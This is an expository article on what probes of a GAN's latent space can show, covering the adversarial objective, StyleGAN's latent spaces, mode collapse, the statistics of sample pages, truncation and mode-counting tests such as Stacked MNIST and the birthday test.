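# What the latent space of a generative adversarial network reveals about what the model has learned

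## How a GAN turns latent codes into images, and what a probe can test

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a model that produces data, most often images, resembling the examples in its training set. It consists of two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a vector of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image, G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the training set and not from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced this design in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). They trained the two networks against each other, D to distinguish real images from generated ones and G to produce images that D could not distinguish from real ones. They compared G to a gang of counterfeiters and D to the police. After training, users normally keep only the generator.

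A generator's latent space is the set of vectors, called latent codes, that it accepts as input. Anyone with a trained generator can probe it by drawing many codes at random, say fifty thousand, moving from one code to another in small steps, or searching for the code whose output matches a given photograph. How much these probes can show about the network depends on what the training objective rewards and which codes count as legitimate inputs.

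### The adversarial objective

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single formula:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the training images, $p_z$ is the distribution of the codes, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over draws. The average over real images is large when D gives them a probability near 1, and the average over codes is large when D gives generated images a probability near 0. Training alternates between adjusting the weights of D to raise V and adjusting the weights of G to lower it. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and colleagues (2021) explain the formula term by term in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* and point out that the average over real images does not contain G, so it is constant for the generator. They also warn that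 "adversarial" has another meaning in machine learning, where it describes inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a trained model err.

G therefore receives no training images and learns only through D. In each update, the training program draws a batch of codes, passes them through G, passes the resulting images through D, and uses backpropagation to work out how a small change in each of G's weights would change D's scores. (Early in training, D scores the poor images so close to zero that the formula gives G almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues had G maximise log D(G(z)) instead.) Goodfellow and colleagues thought this indirect route might be an advantage, since training never copies parts of an image straight into G's weights. But no term in the formula pairs a training photograph with a code, so a generator that produces nothing like that photograph is penalised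 only as far as D's scores reflect the omission. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues, 2026) works with a rival method, implicit maximum likelihood estimation, which addresses this directly by finding the generated image nearest to each training image and pulling it towards that training image.

In theory the gap should not matter. Write $p_g$ for the distribution of the generator's outputs. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

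$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

and putting it back into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The generator's best result is thus a perfect copy of the data distribution, at which point D returns one half everywhere. But the accompanying convergence proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and updates that act on the distribution itself. Real training adjusts the weights of finite networks, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the results, which depend on convexity, do not apply there. So the theory cannot certify that any particular GAN matches its data; somebody has to examine the trained generator.

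### The prior and StyleGAN's two latent spaces

The distribution $p_z$ is the prior. The designer fixes it before training, usually as a standard Gaussian, in which every coordinate of z varies independently around zero. The prior and the generator together determine how often each kind of image appears. For any set A of images,

$$p_g(A) = p_z(\{z : G(z) \in A\})$$

which means that cats make up a tenth of the output exactly when the codes that yield cats hold a tenth of the prior's probability. This $p_g$ is the generated distribution, the image of the prior under G in the mathematical sense. The network contains no explicit formula for it. Goodfellow and colleagues listed that among the disadvantages of GANs, and it is why investigators estimate frequencies by drawing samples.

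Much of the research on latent spaces concerns StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila at NVIDIA introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) and demonstrated on faces, bedrooms, cars and cats. StyleGAN has two latent spaces, Z and W. An eight-layer mapping network turns a code z in the input space Z, a vector of 512 numbers, into another vector of 512 numbers, w, in the intermediate space W. An 18-layer synthesis network then builds the image, starting from the same learned array every time and increasing the resolution from 4×4 pixels to 1024×1024. At each layer, w sets the scale and offset of the feature channels. Separate random noise, added after each convolution, changes small details such as the position of individual hairs. Two runs with the same w and different noise show the same face with differently placed hair, so an experiment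 on latent codes should hold the noise fixed.

Karras and colleagues added W because the prior fixes how codes are distributed in Z. Suppose that the training photographs include no long-haired men. A generator that matches the data can map almost none of Z to them, but the prior leaves no gap in Z for the missing combination, so the mapping from codes to hair length and masculinity has to curve. The mapping network determines how codes are distributed in W, and Karras and colleagues argued that training would therefore make the mapping from W to these features less curved.

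StyleGAN also normalises z to a fixed length before the mapping network, so only the direction of z affects the image. For example, z and 2z give the same image, and Z has no unusually long or short codes to study. The practice goes back to StyleGAN's predecessor, whose latent codes are random points on a 512-dimensional hypersphere (*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, 2017). *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020) likewise describes StyleGAN's z as uniform on a hypersphere.

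W has no such normalisation, and an investigator can give the synthesis network a vector w that no z maps to. Karras and colleagues expected W to contain regions of such vectors and expected the generator to render them badly. Every layer ordinarily receives the same w, but *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) uses an extended space, W+, in which each layer may receive its own vector, because this lowers the error in fitting a given image. Allowing any w, and then a different w for each layer, enlarges the set of pictures that StyleGAN can produce, so whether it can produce a certain picture depends on whether the code must come from Z, W or W+.

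### Whether, how often and how

The claim that a generator "has learned hats" could mean that some permitted code, however improbable, produces a person in a hat. This concerns the generator's range, the set of all outputs it can produce from permitted codes. The claim could also mean that hats appear about as often in generated images as in the training photographs, which concerns the generated distribution. Or it could mean that some activations in the network represent a hat and later layers use them to draw one, which concerns the internal representation. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

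What a generator can produce, what it usually produces and how it produces it are separate questions. Imagine a generator whose code is a single number from a standard Gaussian. It produces a handwritten 1 for codes below 6 and a handwritten 7 for codes above 6, with a narrow band of blends between them. A standard Gaussian exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, so a sample of 50,000 images has roughly one chance in 20,000 of containing even one 7. An investigator who samples will report that the model cannot produce sevens. Another who takes a real 7 and searches for its code will find one near 6.5 and report that it can. The second investigator is right about the generator's range. The first has correctly observed that sevens are missing from the output but has drawn too strong a conclusion from it. Neither has learned how the network produces the digits. It might build both from a shared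 stem, adding a bar for the 7, or it might hold two complete templates. Two generators could differ in this way and still return the same image for every code, so only studying their intermediate activations would tell them apart.

Real latent spaces also contain codes that sampling from the prior practically never produces. The survey *GAN Inversion* (2021) mentions the "soap bubble" effect, in which most of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies close to the surface of a hypersphere. In 512 dimensions, the length of a random code is nearly always close to 22.6, and the chance of a code less than half that long is below one in $10^{70}$. The zero vector is a valid input to a generator that does not normalise its codes, but a random code will practically never fall near it, even though the Gaussian density is highest there. The image it produces is not necessarily rare, since some code near the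 hypersphere may give nearly the same output.

### Mode collapse and its neighbours

A mode is a distinct cluster or kind of data in the training distribution, such as one digit class. Mode collapse is a loss of variety in the generated distribution compared with the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario", in which G maps so many values of z to the same output that it cannot match the diversity of the data. It is called mode dropping when whole kinds of data are missing or much too rare, as the sevens are above, and intra-mode collapse when a kind is present but has too little variety. Researchers use these terms loosely. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mode collapse from mode dropping in a footnote and then uses the terms interchangeably, while *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One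 Collapse in GANs* (Lin, Huang and Liu, 2026) calls the intra-mode form "many-to-one collapse".

Mode dropping can be extreme. *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025) compares generators of household power data. The real traces of a coffee maker fall into six recurring patterns, none of which accounts for more than 33% of the traces. Each of the seven baseline generators produced a single pattern in at least 91% of its traces, and five of them produced only one pattern.

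Intra-mode collapse is easier to miss. Lin and colleagues trained small GANs on points arranged in a ring. A GAN with a gradient penalty, a common stabiliser of training, scored 0.948 on recall, which checks whether generated samples reach the different parts of the data, but only 0.372 on coverage, which is more sensitive to how evenly they fill those parts. Adding a loss term that rewards distinguishable outputs for distinct codes raised the plain GAN's coverage from 0.336 to 0.851. These results show that a generator can reach nearly all parts of the data and still concentrate its samples in a few places. The data are two-dimensional, however, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about photographs.

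Huang and colleagues attribute mode dropping to the training objective. The standard loss only requires D to separate real from generated data. Where a single boundary does that, G can lower its loss by moving all its samples just past the boundary, no matter where they land on the other side. Huang and colleagues instead use a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one and so maintains a boundary near every real sample. They tested it on Stacked MNIST, a digit dataset with 1,000 equally common modes. With the same small network and the same two gradient penalties, the standard loss recovered 693 modes and the relativistic loss recovered all 1,000. They built their R3GAN model on this loss, but Lin and colleagues still found many-to-one collapse when they trained R3GAN on two-dimensional toy data.

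A degenerate region is a part of latent space where outputs are unrealistic, almost constant, or change abruptly. The term refers to a set of codes, whereas mode collapse refers to how often the generator produces each kind of output. A region of unrealistic outputs barely affects the samples if it holds almost none of the prior's probability. A region of near-constant output that holds a large share of that probability is likely to show up as intra-mode collapse, meaning too little variety within a mode. Some unrealistic outputs are hard to avoid when a continuous generator has to cover modes that lie far apart.

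Overfitting and model collapse both resemble mode collapse. An overfitted generator reproduces training images and represents unseen ones poorly, but its output may be as varied as the training set. A generator with mode collapse produces too few kinds of image, though the images themselves can be new. A generator that repeats a handful of training photographs has both problems. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse as the result of training models on the output of earlier models, which makes them overfit the frequent patterns and get worse at the rare ones. Mode collapse can occur in a single GAN trained only on real photographs.

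### GANs in 2026

Diffusion models and the related flow-matching models have displaced GANs as the usual way to generate images at scale. They turn noise into an image gradually, typically over tens to hundreds of network evaluations, whereas a GAN needs only one. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues credit them with the strongest current baselines on Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far the features of generated images differ from those of real ones (lower is better). GANs have often scaled less well, as *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) acknowledges, but research on them continues. R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on 256-pixel faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, though Huang and colleagues did not test it on high-resolution ImageNet or on text-to-image generation. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) reported 2.18 on ImageNet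 at 256 pixels. Adversarial losses are also still used in distillation, which trains a fast student model to do in one or a few steps what a slow diffusion model does in many. *ROAD* (2026) and *NitroFusion2* (2026) apply them to text-to-image models, and *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025) applies them to video. In one-step use, the student in *NitroFusion2* maps Gaussian noise and a text prompt to a finished image in compressed form, so many probes designed for GANs should also work on it. Researchers still report mode collapse, and a good FID can hide it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured a slightly better FID for StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN, than for the diffusion model EDM (1.86 against 1.96), but a lower recall (0.467 against 0.618). Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues are promoting a competitor to both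 models, but Huang and colleagues, who build GANs, report the same recall for StyleGAN-XL to two decimal places.

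## What a single sample can and cannot establish

The simplest way to judge a GAN is to look at an image it has produced. Suppose that a generator trained on photographs of birds produces a sharp, realistic goldfinch. This proves that at least one permitted code yields a realistic goldfinch. To conclude that the model has learned birds, a viewer must also assume that most of its outputs look this good, that they vary as much as real birds do, and that the goldfinch is not a copy of a training photograph. One image gives little or no support for any of these assumptions.

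A single image is evidence of how often a generator's outputs are convincing only if its code was drawn at random from the prior. Even then, the evidence is weak. If just 5% of the outputs were convincing, a random draw would still be convincing one time in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one good draw shows only that at least 5% of the outputs are good. An image that someone picked from a batch of unknown size shows even less. A single image also can't establish variety, because a generator that turned every code into the same goldfinch would produce a convincing image on every draw.

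A bad image is equally weak evidence about the typical output, since a random draw from a generator that does well 95% of the time will sometimes be bad. A bad image may still help with diagnosis. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes samples as useful for building intuition about why a model fails, but warns that they can mislead about how well the model fits the data distribution.

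Asking many people gives a better measure of realism but not of variety. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) describes an experiment in which volunteers saw images for 50 milliseconds to 2 seconds and judged whether each was real. They accepted over 90% of real photographs, about 40% of images from one version of LAPGAN (an early successor to the original GAN), and at most 10% of images from the original GAN. Borji objects that such tests do not measure diversity and may favour models that overfit. He adds that mode dropping generally makes samples look better, because the model can concentrate on a few common kinds of image. Realistic samples are therefore no evidence against mode dropping. *TequilaGAN* (2018) notes that researchers who proposed new GANs often reported seeing no mode collapse on visual inspection, while practitioners filed many complaints about it on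 GitHub.

### A model that replays its training images

A lookup table that stores the training images and returns one at random would produce flawless samples. Each would be a real photograph, so no viewer could fault it, yet the table could never produce a photograph that it had not stored. Theis and colleagues used this example to separate the look of a model's samples from its log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well a model fits data. For N test images that the model did not see in training, the average log-likelihood is

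$$L(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(x_i)$$

where $q(x_i)$ is the probability density that the model assigns to test image $x_i$. To give the lookup table a density, they added a little Gaussian noise to each stored image. If the noise is too faint to see, the samples still look perfect. But a new photograph differs from every stored one by far more than the noise, so the table assigns it almost no density and L is very poor.

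The reverse can happen too. Let p be an excellent model and q a terrible one, such as white noise, and build a mixture that draws from p 1% of the time and from q 99% of the time. Almost every sample is noise. For any image x, however,

$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \geq \log p(x) - \log 100$$

so the mixture's log-likelihood is at most log 100, or about 4.61, below that of p alone. Even for the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10, log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands, so a loss of 4.61 is negligible. The mixture may also work well in practice. When it has to fill in missing pixels in a real photograph, p assigns the visible part so much more density than q does that the prediction comes almost entirely from p.

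Theis and colleagues then replaced the white noise with the lookup table. In this mixture, 99% of the samples look like real photographs, and the log-likelihood is again at most 4.61 nats lower than the good model's. Both mixtures contain the same good model at the same weight, but a viewer who judged them by single samples would call the noisy one worthless and the other nearly perfect.

Log-likelihood is not a fair score for GANs because a generator provides no density. A generator with a code of 512 numbers can reach only a thin surface in the space of million-pixel images, and nearly every real photograph lies at least slightly off that surface. The lookup-table objection still applies to GANs, since a generator could approximate the table by mapping large regions of latent space to stored photographs, with narrow transitions between them. The usual check for this compares each sample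 with its nearest training image, but it can miss a copy shifted by only two pixels.

Theis and colleagues also gave a reason to expect good samples and missing modes to occur together. They fitted a single Gaussian to data from several Gaussian clusters. When they minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the quantity an ideal GAN minimises, the Gaussian matched one cluster and ignored other parts of the data. When they maximised the likelihood, it spread over all the clusters and the empty space between them. The first Gaussian represents the whole dataset worse, but its samples would look more typical of the data. Real GANs may behave differently because, as Theis and colleagues caution, the objective they optimise in practice can be very different from this divergence.

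### Missing modes on a page of samples

A page of random samples is better evidence than one image, and simple arithmetic shows how much better. If a mode has share p of the generated distribution, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A mode with 1% of the probability is therefore absent from 100 samples 37% of the time and from 300 samples about 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest share that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with not seeing the mode:

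$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Random samples | Chance that a 1% mode is absent | Upper limit on the share of an unseen kind (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 11% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.3% |

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants and warns that seeing no cases does not show that a drug never causes the effect. Likewise, a generator may still produce something that is missing from its samples, such as the very rare sevens of the imaginary digit model.

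*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. The same question applies to a page of images. If a viewer recognises a rare kind of bird only half the time, the sample is effectively half as large, so the upper limit doubles to about 6/n.

The rule applies only to a kind that the viewer chose before looking. If a perfect generator models a dataset with 100 equally common modes, a page of 100 random samples will lack about 37 of them, and a page of 300 will lack about five. Someone who scans either page for anything missing will find something, even though the generator has no fault. On average, it takes about 519 draws to see all 100 modes. For this reason, statistical tests of variety use thousands of samples and do not rely on a person to notice gaps.

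If a kind of image is missing from a sample, that is evidence of mode dropping only when the upper limit on how often the generator produces it is below its share of the training data. If that share is 1%, absence from 100 generated images does not show mode dropping, and absence from 300 is borderline. Showing that the generator produces that kind at less than a tenth of its rate in the training data would take about 3,000 images without a single example.

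### How selection and truncation mislead viewers

All of this arithmetic assumes that the samples are random draws from the prior, but published images often are not. Suppose again that only 5% of a generator's outputs are convincing. Five hundred draws will contain about 25 convincing images, enough to fill a 5×5 grid. If those 25 had been the only draws, they would have shown with 95% confidence that at least 89% of the generator's outputs are convincing. A reader who does not know about the other 475 will greatly overestimate the generator, even though it did produce every image in the grid.

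Truncation, which restricts codes to the typical ones, has a similar effect to picking images by hand. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) introduced BigGAN, which generates images in 1,000 categories, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, and found that truncation improved individual images but reduced variety. At the extreme setting, StyleGAN produces only a single image. For a model trained on faces, Karras and colleagues called this image "a sort of an average face". A viewer who does not know about the truncation may think the generator is more reliable than it is, or may see how alike the images are and wrongly diagnose mode collapse. Truncation can also make a model look worse, since some of Brock and colleagues' larger models produced visible artefacts when given truncated codes.

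A truncation threshold that sounds mild can exclude nearly all ordinary codes. One version of BigGAN has codes of 120 numbers, and a threshold of 2 requires each number to lie between −2 and 2. Only about one ordinary code in 270 meets this condition. With a threshold of 1, only about one in $10^{20}$ does. The excluded codes may produce similar images, but a page of truncated samples cannot show whether they do. If a kind of image is absent from such a page, the rule of three limits only its share of the truncated output.

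*Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) measured how truncation affects face images from StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. Moving codes halfway to the average worsened the FID from about 37 to about 81, even though truncation is meant to avoid unrealistic images. The truncated images were also easier to recognise as fake. A classifier trained on truncated images from one StyleGAN2 could detect those from another trained independently. The researchers attributed this to the loss of diversity and left truncation out of their main experiments.

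### Automatically composed galleries

Zhang and Banovic (2021) argued in *Method for Exploring Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) via Automatically Generated Image Galleries* that a wide threshold lets in poor images, a narrow one yields near-duplicates, and nobody can know in advance which threshold suits a given category. They tried to replace this arbitrary threshold by learning from people which codes give realistic images, and then drawing new codes from the same parts of latent space.

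Zhang and Banovic began with an interactive tool for BigGAN. It shows a grid of 25 images produced from evenly spaced codes on a plane through latent space. The user can zoom in on an image, move across the plane or switch to another plane. They recruited 367 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to find photorealistic images in ten categories, including domes, cups, Irish setters and tuskers. The participants selected 10,026 images.

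Another 1,622 people rated these selections, with at least two ratings for each image. Of the images, 79.94% looked photorealistic to at least one rater, ranging from 59.75% of the tuskers to 91.06% of the headlands. That is a lenient standard, and the raters hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.04 and 0.16 in every category. One person's judgment of one image is evidently unreliable, even when the only question is whether the image looks real.

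For the final comparison, Zhang and Banovic kept the images that at least 75% of raters had accepted, fitted a probability distribution to the images' codes, and drew new codes from it. They compared the resulting galleries with ones made using truncation at 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.04. Each of 1,000 new participants saw a gallery from one method and one category and marked the photorealistic images that occurred only once. A gallery therefore scored well only if its images were both realistic and varied.

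Zhang and Banovic's method differed significantly only from truncation at 0.04 (p = 0.0002), the most extreme setting, and not from truncation at 2, 1 or 0.5. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the method gave better and more diverse images than the existing baselines. Truncation at 2 and at 1 also beat 0.04. With about 20 participants for each combination of method and category, the study could have missed moderate differences. It does show that viewers can form different impressions of the same generator when the rule for choosing codes changes.

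The composed galleries also show that BigGAN can produce realistic images of a category, but not how often it does so, because people had already removed the failures from the images that guided the sampling. Zhang and Banovic chose tuskers partly because BigGAN's images of them had looked exceptionally poor, and they suspected that the model had a general problem with asymmetric objects. Participants still found tuskers that raters accepted, so a random bad tusker would have been a poor guide to what BigGAN could produce. The accepted tuskers had been selected, though, so any one of them would have been a poor guide to what it usually produced.

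### GAN images as scientific observations

Misreading a GAN's image matters more when the image stands in for something nobody has seen clearly. In *Latent Deep Space* (2021), Offert argues that GANs in the sciences "pass" as optical media. Their images look as if they came from a better telescope or scanner, but in his view they show "a technically and historically predetermined space of visual possibilities".

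Offert's main example is a method for sharpening pictures of galaxies. Schawinski and colleagues (2017) artificially degraded clear images and trained a GAN to recover the originals. The network restored detail beyond the deconvolution limit, the most that conventional methods can recover from the measurement alone. Offert argues that the additional detail must come from what the network learned from its training images. Schawinski and colleagues reported that the method failed on objects that were rare or absent in the training set.

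Offert accepts that any method for recovering lost detail needs assumptions, but he objects that GANs "fail silently". Noise in a telescope image is recognizable as noise until a GAN replaces it with plausible detail. The GAN returns a coherent galaxy whether or not the measurement supports one, so a reader cannot tell from the image which parts the telescope recorded.

Offert gives an example from Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), who trained a GAN to translate one type of MRI scan into another. They deliberately put different proportions of tumour images in the two training sets, and the translated scans then gained or lost tumours. He also discusses Shen and colleagues (2019), who used brain scans to reconstruct pictures that people were looking at. Their reconstructions were rough silhouettes until they added a GAN, which produced recognisable objects. The test pictures came from ImageNet,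 on which the generator had also been trained, and Offert thinks this made good reconstructions easier.

The galaxy network's output depended on the degraded image it received, and it did well compared with earlier methods on galaxies whose originals were known, as Offert acknowledges. It could therefore convey real information about a new galaxy that resembled the training examples. Offert's conclusion that a GAN used as an instrument can show scientists only what they already know is too strong. The objection is strongest for unfamiliar objects, where a discovery would matter most and the training set offers the least guidance.

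One reply to Offert is that the fault lies in presenting a single reconstruction as if it were the observation. An analyst could instead draw many codes in proportion to

$$p(z \mid y) \propto p_z(z)\, p(y \mid G(z))$$

where y is the measurement and $p(y \mid G(z))$ is the probability that the instrument would record y if G(z) were the true scene. Suppose that 30 of 100 ordinary samples from the generator have spiral arms, but 95 of 100 reconstructions do. The measurement has then made spiral arms much more likely, and the analyst can report by how much. If only 30 of the reconstructions had them, the measurement would have contributed nothing on that point, however sharp the arms looked in any one picture. Reporting the results this way removes much of the concealment to which Offert objects. It also suits the advice of Theis and colleagues to match the evaluation to the application. They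 note that a single plausible image may be enough for some kinds of reconstruction, such as filling a gap in a photograph, but an astronomer who wants to know whether the arms exist needs more.

The stated uncertainty covers only the images that the generator can produce, weighted by how often it produces them. If the true galaxy is of a kind that the generator does not produce, all 100 reconstructions may agree on a feature that does not exist. The analyst can blur each reconstruction as the telescope would and compare it with the measurement, but this cannot reveal errors in details too fine for the telescope to record. Testing the method on galaxies whose true appearance is known, including rare ones, would show how far to trust the percentages.

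## Detecting mode collapse from many samples

A few thousand random samples can show that a generator has dropped a mode, if someone can tell which mode each sample belongs to. This is difficult with photographs because nobody has a list of the modes. Researchers therefore developed their counting methods on artificial datasets whose modes they knew, then looked for measures that work without a list.

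### Counting modes in artificial data

The simplest of these datasets are sets of points in a plane. *PacGAN* (2017) describes two common ones. The 2D ring has eight Gaussian clusters evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The 2D grid has 25 clusters in five rows of five, spaced two units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. In *VEEGAN* (2017), Srivastava, Russell and colleagues drew 2,500 points from each trained generator and called a point high-quality if it lay within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster centre. They counted a cluster as captured if it was the nearest cluster to at least one high-quality point.

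Both numbers are needed. On the ring, a plain GAN placed 99.3% of its points near a centre, but always the same one. A perfect generator would score slightly lower, because only 98.9% of a two-dimensional Gaussian lies within three standard deviations. An unrolled GAN failed in the opposite way on the grid. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method, which trains the generator against a discriminator several updates ahead, so that the generator no longer benefits from moving every sample to one spot that currently fools the discriminator. When Srivastava and colleagues tested it, it captured 23.6 of the 25 clusters on average, but only 16% of its points were high-quality. It had scattered points so widely that a few landed near almost every centre.

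The count also depends on how many points a cluster needs to be included. Each grid cluster holds 4% of the data, so a perfect generator puts about 100 of 2,500 points there. A generator that produced one cluster at a hundredth of the proper rate would put one point there on average. If a single point were enough, that cluster would still be included about 63% of the time. In *Dist-GAN*, Tran, Bui and Cheung (2018) used a stricter threshold, requiring at least 20 of 2,000 points in a cluster, a quarter of the expected 80.

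Results for the same method vary widely between papers. On the grid, a plain GAN captured 3.3 of the 25 clusters in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, 17.3 in *PacGAN* and 21.5 in Tran and colleagues' experiments. The networks and training settings differed, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some settings let a plain GAN recover all 25. Even with one architecture, a method can do well on one dataset and badly on another. In *PacGAN*, minibatch discrimination, which lets the discriminator compare the images in a batch, captured 23.8 of 25 clusters on the grid but only 4.3 of 8 on the ring. A low count is therefore only weak evidence about a method, though it is good evidence about the particular generator tested.

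### A thousand triples of digits

Stacked MNIST extends the same procedure to more realistic images. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally common modes. Srivastava and colleagues generated 26,000 images, had a trained digit classifier label each channel, and counted a mode as captured if its triple of digits appeared at least once. A perfect generator would produce each triple about 26 times and almost never miss one.

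The classifier has to assign a digit to every channel, even one that contains a meaningless blob, and its errors can add modes that the generator never produced. Suppose a generator always draws three zeros, and the classifier misreads 1% of digits, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. Among 26,000 images it would misread about 780 digits, and the count would be about 35 modes instead of one. Some real GANs have scored lower than 35. Adversarially learned inference (ALI), a GAN that also learns to map images back to codes, scored 16.

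A count of modes also ignores how evenly the generator produces them. Researchers therefore report the Kullback–Leibler divergence as well:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of generated images in mode i and $p_i$ is the true share, here 1/1,000. A generator that spread its output evenly over k modes would score log(1,000/k). Srivastava and colleagues measured 99 modes and a divergence of 3.40 for DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. Solving 3.40 = log(1,000/k) gives k ≈ 33, so the output was as concentrated as if it had been spread evenly over only 33 modes.

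*PacGAN* modified DCGAN so that the discriminator judges two or more images together, either all real or all generated. This makes a lack of variety easier to detect. With pairs of images, the generator captured all 1,000 modes in each of ten trials, with a divergence of 0.06. Smaller discriminators made the task harder:

| Method | Modes captured, discriminator a quarter the size of the generator | Modes captured, discriminator half the size of the generator |
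|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN (Metz and colleagues) | 30.6 | 628.0 |
| Unrolled GAN, 10 steps (Metz and colleagues) | 327.2 | 817.4 |
| DCGAN judging pairs (*PacGAN*) | 484.5 | 840.7 |
| Dist-GAN (Tran and colleagues) | 859.5 | 917.9 |

Doubling the relative size of the discriminator raised the standard GAN's count about twentyfold. The gaps between methods are also much narrower in the right-hand column. The comparison is not quite even, because the *PacGAN* experiments trained their models five times as long as Metz and colleagues did.

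Srivastava and colleagues stopped counting classes when they moved to CIFAR-10. Each of its ten classes contains more than one mode, because pictures of one class, such as dogs, vary far more than pictures of one digit. A generator could therefore produce all ten classes and still leave out most kinds of dog.

### Colouring latent space by class

A classifier can also show where in latent space each kind of output comes from. Tran and colleagues trained GANs on ordinary MNIST digits with a code of only two numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They generated digits from 55,000 codes, labelled them with a trained classifier, and plotted each code as a point in a square, coloured by label. Because the prior is uniform, the fraction of the square in one colour equals the fraction of generated images with that label. The map thus illustrates the formula $p_g(A) = p_z(\{z : G(z) \in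 A\})$.

DCGAN's map had only small areas of 5s and 9s, near two corners, which is mode dropping. WGAN-GP, a GAN with a gradient penalty, produced every digit, but the codes for each digit were split among many separate regions. A table of digit frequencies would not have shown how the codes were arranged.

Tran and colleagues describe mode collapse as a state in which distant codes give nearly identical images, and they read large areas of one colour as a sign of it. But a generator without mode collapse can also produce large areas of one colour, because a perfect generator must devote about a tenth of the square to each digit, and many codes for the digit 1 will therefore be far apart. The colours also don't show variety within a digit, so a generator with one style of 1 could have the same map as a generator with a hundred. The map can therefore show mode dropping but not intra-mode collapse.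 It is also hard to extend to a code of 512 numbers, because a flat slice through that space need not contain the digits in the same proportions as samples from the prior.

### The birthday test

Repeated images can reveal a lack of variety even when nobody can list the modes. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above one half, although there are 366 possible birthdays. Arora and Zhang (2017) applied this reasoning to generated images in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, and Arora, Risteski and Zhang later presented the test in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* at a machine-learning conference.

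Consider a generator that produces N different images with equal probability. If the first i draws were all different, the next draw avoids them with probability 1 − i/N. The chance that s draws contain no repeat is therefore

$$\prod_{i=1}^{s-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{N}\right) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{s^2}{2N}\right)$$

and the chance of at least one repeat is about $1 - \exp(-s^2/2N)$. Setting this to one half gives

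$$N \approx \frac{s^2}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72\,s^2$$

If a batch of 400 images has even odds of containing a repeat, N is about 115,000. A batch this small is enough because 400 images form 79,800 pairs.

Generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. They used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, had people judge whether any pair showed the same image, and repeated this with new batches. N is therefore roughly the number of generated images that a person can tell apart. The program could miss duplicates, which would make N too high, so they treat their estimates as upper bounds.

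On CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, DCGAN reached even odds of a repeat at about 400 images. Arora and Zhang used the rougher rule N ≈ s², which gives 160,000. The exact formula also gives a number smaller than the training set. ALI needed about 1,000 images, or N ≈ 720,000 by the exact formula. The closest training photographs differed from the duplicated faces, so the generators were not simply copying training images. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the number of images needed for even odds varied greatly by class. It was 500 for birds but 50 for cars and frogs, which implies only about 1,800 distinguishable cars.

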